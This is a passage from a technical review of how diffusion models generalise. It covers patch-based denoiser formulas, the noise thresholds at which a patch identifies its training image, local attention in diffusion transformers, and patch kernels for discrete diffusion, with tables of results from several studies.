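| Second trained network | 0.85 | 0.98 | 0.97 |

The r² of 0.30 for Kamb and Ganguli's formula on CIFAR-10 is far below the 0.95 they reported. One reason may be that the formula was tested on different networks. Kamb and Ganguli used small ones, while the U-Net of Ho and colleagues can combine information from the whole image even without attention. The two papers also summarise their results differently, one by the median and the other by the mean. A high r² for one small network therefore doesn't reliably show how well the formula will fit another network.

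There is good evidence that data statistics determine which pixels matter at each noise level, but this does not show that they explain generalisation. The empirical denoiser minimises the loss on the same training images, with the same correlations, yet it copies them. Something else must stop the network from learning this denoiser, such as its architecture or too little training time. The response maps are also averages over many inputs, so they miss any dependence on the content of the image.

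### How large a patch can be before it identifies its source

Patch formulas also memorise if the patches are too large. Hunt and colleagues study a general class of denoisers in which the estimate for pixel q depends on some restricted observation C of the noisy image:

D_q = Σ_i P(i|C) x_{i,q}.

Here P(i|C) is the probability that training image i produced the observation C. C can be the whole image, a square patch or any other reduced version of the input, so the class includes the empirical denoiser and the patch formulas.

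If I is the mutual information between the observation C and the clean image, the entropy of these probabilities is ln n − I when this is positive and zero otherwise, so the weight is spread over roughly n e^(−I) images. When I reaches ln n, all the weight is on a single training image, and the pixel's estimate is copied from that image. The threshold for whole images is the special case in which C is the entire noisy input.

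For independent pixels, the whole-image condition, (d/2) ln(1 + s²/σ²) = ln n, also holds for patches if d counts only the values in the patch. With s = 0.5 and n = 50,000, a 5 by 5 colour patch has d = 75, which gives σ = 0.86:

| Observation | Pixel values | Noise level at which one image takes over |
|---|---|---|
| 3 × 3 patch | 27 | 0.45 |
| 5 × 5 patch | 75 | 0.86 |
| 11 × 11 patch | 363 | 2.0 |
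| Whole 32 × 32 image | 3,072 | 5.9 |

At σ = 3, the average for a 5 by 5 patch effectively includes about 18,000 images, while the average for a whole image effectively includes only one. At σ = 1, the patch average includes about 12. For both patches and whole images, correlations between real pixels lower the noise level at which the average narrows to a few images.

A denoiser can avoid collapse throughout sampling if its patches shrink as the noise falls, roughly in proportion to σ. A patch that is too small may leave out useful context, so the best patch is about as large as it can be without identifying the training image it came from. In an example at σ = 1, Hunt and colleagues found that 7 by 7 patches worked best on an unseen image. Patches of 5 by 5 gave poor estimates for both training and unseen images. With 15 by 15 patches, the formula reproduced the training image perfectly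 but failed on the unseen one.

Below the threshold, each pixel takes its value from one training image, but neighbouring pixels can take theirs from different ones, as in the half-white, half-black row. The result still need not copy a whole training image.

The patch size needed for good denoising also grows with the noise, and for natural images the two sizes grow at almost the same rate. Photographs look statistically similar at different magnifications. If this similarity were exact, the number of training images n needed to avoid collapse would not depend on the size of the image. When the similarity is slightly inexact, Hunt and colleagues find that ln n must grow as the side length of the image to the power ε, with ε between about 0.1 and 0.3. If 50,000 images were just enough at 32 by 32 pixels and ε were 0.2, about 250,000 would be enough at 64 by 64. For the whole-image average,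 ln n would have to grow in proportion to the number of pixels.

They compared the patch formula with U-Nets that contain self-attention and with diffusion transformers, each trained on 10,000 images. They chose the patch sizes by testing the formula on held-out photographs, without looking at the networks, so this is a stricter test than fitting the width to a network's output. The agreement was highest after 10 to 30 epochs, meaning passes through the training set. The table gives the median r²:

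| Dataset | Transformer, 30 epochs | Transformer, 400 epochs | U-Net, 30 epochs | U-Net, 400 epochs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CelebA | 0.91 | 0.87 | 0.89 | 0.87 |
| CIFAR-10 | 0.91 | 0.88 | 0.90 | 0.87 |
| MNIST | 0.90 | 0.81 | 0.85 | 0.80 |
| Fashion-MNIST | 0.94 | 0.92 | 0.93 | 0.92 |

The decline does not seem to be a sign of copying, because transformers trained on different subsets still produced similar images later in training. By then the images had become coherent over larger distances, and Hunt and colleagues note that r² understates how different the pictures look at that stage. Patch averaging therefore describes an early stage of learning well, but a fully trained model also learns relationships between distant parts of the image, which the formula leaves out.

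The theory also does not explain why a network would restrict its observations, and it cannot represent other tendencies, such as a preference for linear functions. Stopping training early would keep a network close to the patch formula for longer, but the later, more coherent images show that a model can leave that stage and still generalise.

### Local attention in diffusion transformers

Transformers have no built-in preference for nearby patches, so their locality has to come from what attention learns. When An and colleagues trained diffusion transformers on 10, 1,000 and 100,000 images, attention became more concentrated around each token as the training set grew. This is only a correlation, so they also forced it. They restricted some of the 12 attention layers to windows around each token and measured the Fréchet inception distance:

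| Layers with windows | CelebA, 10,000 images | CelebA, 100,000 | ImageNet, 10,000 | ImageNet, 100,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 9.7 | 2.6 | 52.6 | 17.3 |
| First six | 8.5 | 2.5 | 43.9 | 18.1 |
| Last six | 18.1 | 2.4 | 59.9 | 17.6 |
| First nine, narrower windows | 7.2 | 3.1 | 29.3 | 23.8 |

Windows in the early layers improved the images when training data were scarce, and they narrowed the gap between errors on training images and errors on unseen ones. With 100,000 images they made little difference or did harm. Windows in the last layers made the results worse with 10,000 images. Locality thus seems to compensate for a lack of data, but to make results worse once the network has enough data to learn which distant patches matter.

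Later measurements support part of this. *Exploring Diffusion Transformer Designs via Grafting* (2025) finds that in 15 of the 28 attention layers of DiT-XL/2, more than half of the attention goes to tokens within 32 places in the sequence, about twice the share that uniform attention would give. But the first layers are not local, although windows helped there in the smaller models. Replacing every attention layer with sliding-window attention raised the Fréchet inception distance from 2.27 to 53.9, so the model depends heavily on long-range attention in at least some layers.

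In *How Do DiTs Denoise?*, Kang, Chen and Cheng (2026) directly tested which patches are useful. They had a trained transformer denoise a patch using only selected parts of the noisy image, and measured how much the error rose over using the whole image. They selected the parts by distance, average response, the linear filter or the attention weights for that image. All the earlier patch formulas use a fixed rule for each position and noise level, while attention can choose different patches for each image.

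Kang and colleagues found that at low noise (σ around 0.1), choosing patches by the attention weights for the particular image worked best, with a clear advantage at 32 patches. At high noise (σ around 9), choosing them by distance worked as well or better, especially on ImageNet. Patches chosen by one model's attention also helped a model of a different size, which suggests that the choice depends more on the images than on the network. These results confirm that nearby context matters, but a fixed window does not fully describe attention when the image is nearly clean.

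These results are compatible with mean denoising, in which attention averages noisy tokens that share a pattern. Similar patches are often neighbours, as in a clear sky, so this averaging would often look local. When a pattern recurs far away, as with windows on a building, mean denoising would also use the distant copies, which an average over only nearby tokens would miss. The low-noise result fits attention by content better than attention by distance. At high noise, it is hard to tell which tokens are similar, so position may be the better guide.

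Some evidence also counts against a close match. An and colleagues found that the attention maps in their models changed little from one image to another, which suggests that the maps depended more on position than on content. None of these experiments measures whether attention spreads its weight evenly over similar tokens, or whether noise cancels in the average. They show which patches a transformer uses, but a useful patch may supply information about shape or lighting without belonging to the same pattern.

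### Patches of discrete data

The patch formula also has a version for data made of symbols. Bechara, Neogi and colleagues (2026), in *A Boltzmann Kernel for Discrete Diffusion*, consider models whose noise replaces tokens with random ones from a vocabulary of K symbols. The number of mismatched tokens takes the place of squared distance, and each mismatch divides a training patch's weight by

1 + αK/(1 − α),

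where α is the probability that the noise leaves a token alone. With two symbols and α = 0.5, each mismatch divides the weight by three.

The experiments used convolutional networks trained on 5,000 images with reduced colours. For CIFAR-10 with eight symbols, the network and the formula agreed on the most likely token 92% of the time with 3 by 3 patches and 82% with 7 by 7 patches. Larger patches have more possible contents, so the training set covers a smaller share of them and the network has to fill in the rest.

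The formula does not carry over directly to masked diffusion, which hides tokens instead of replacing them. For masked diffusion, the exact solution uses only training patches that match every visible token. It is undefined when no patch does, although real networks still produce an output. Bechara and colleagues got a much closer fit by also allowing imperfect matches, but they had to estimate the mismatch penalty from the trained network.
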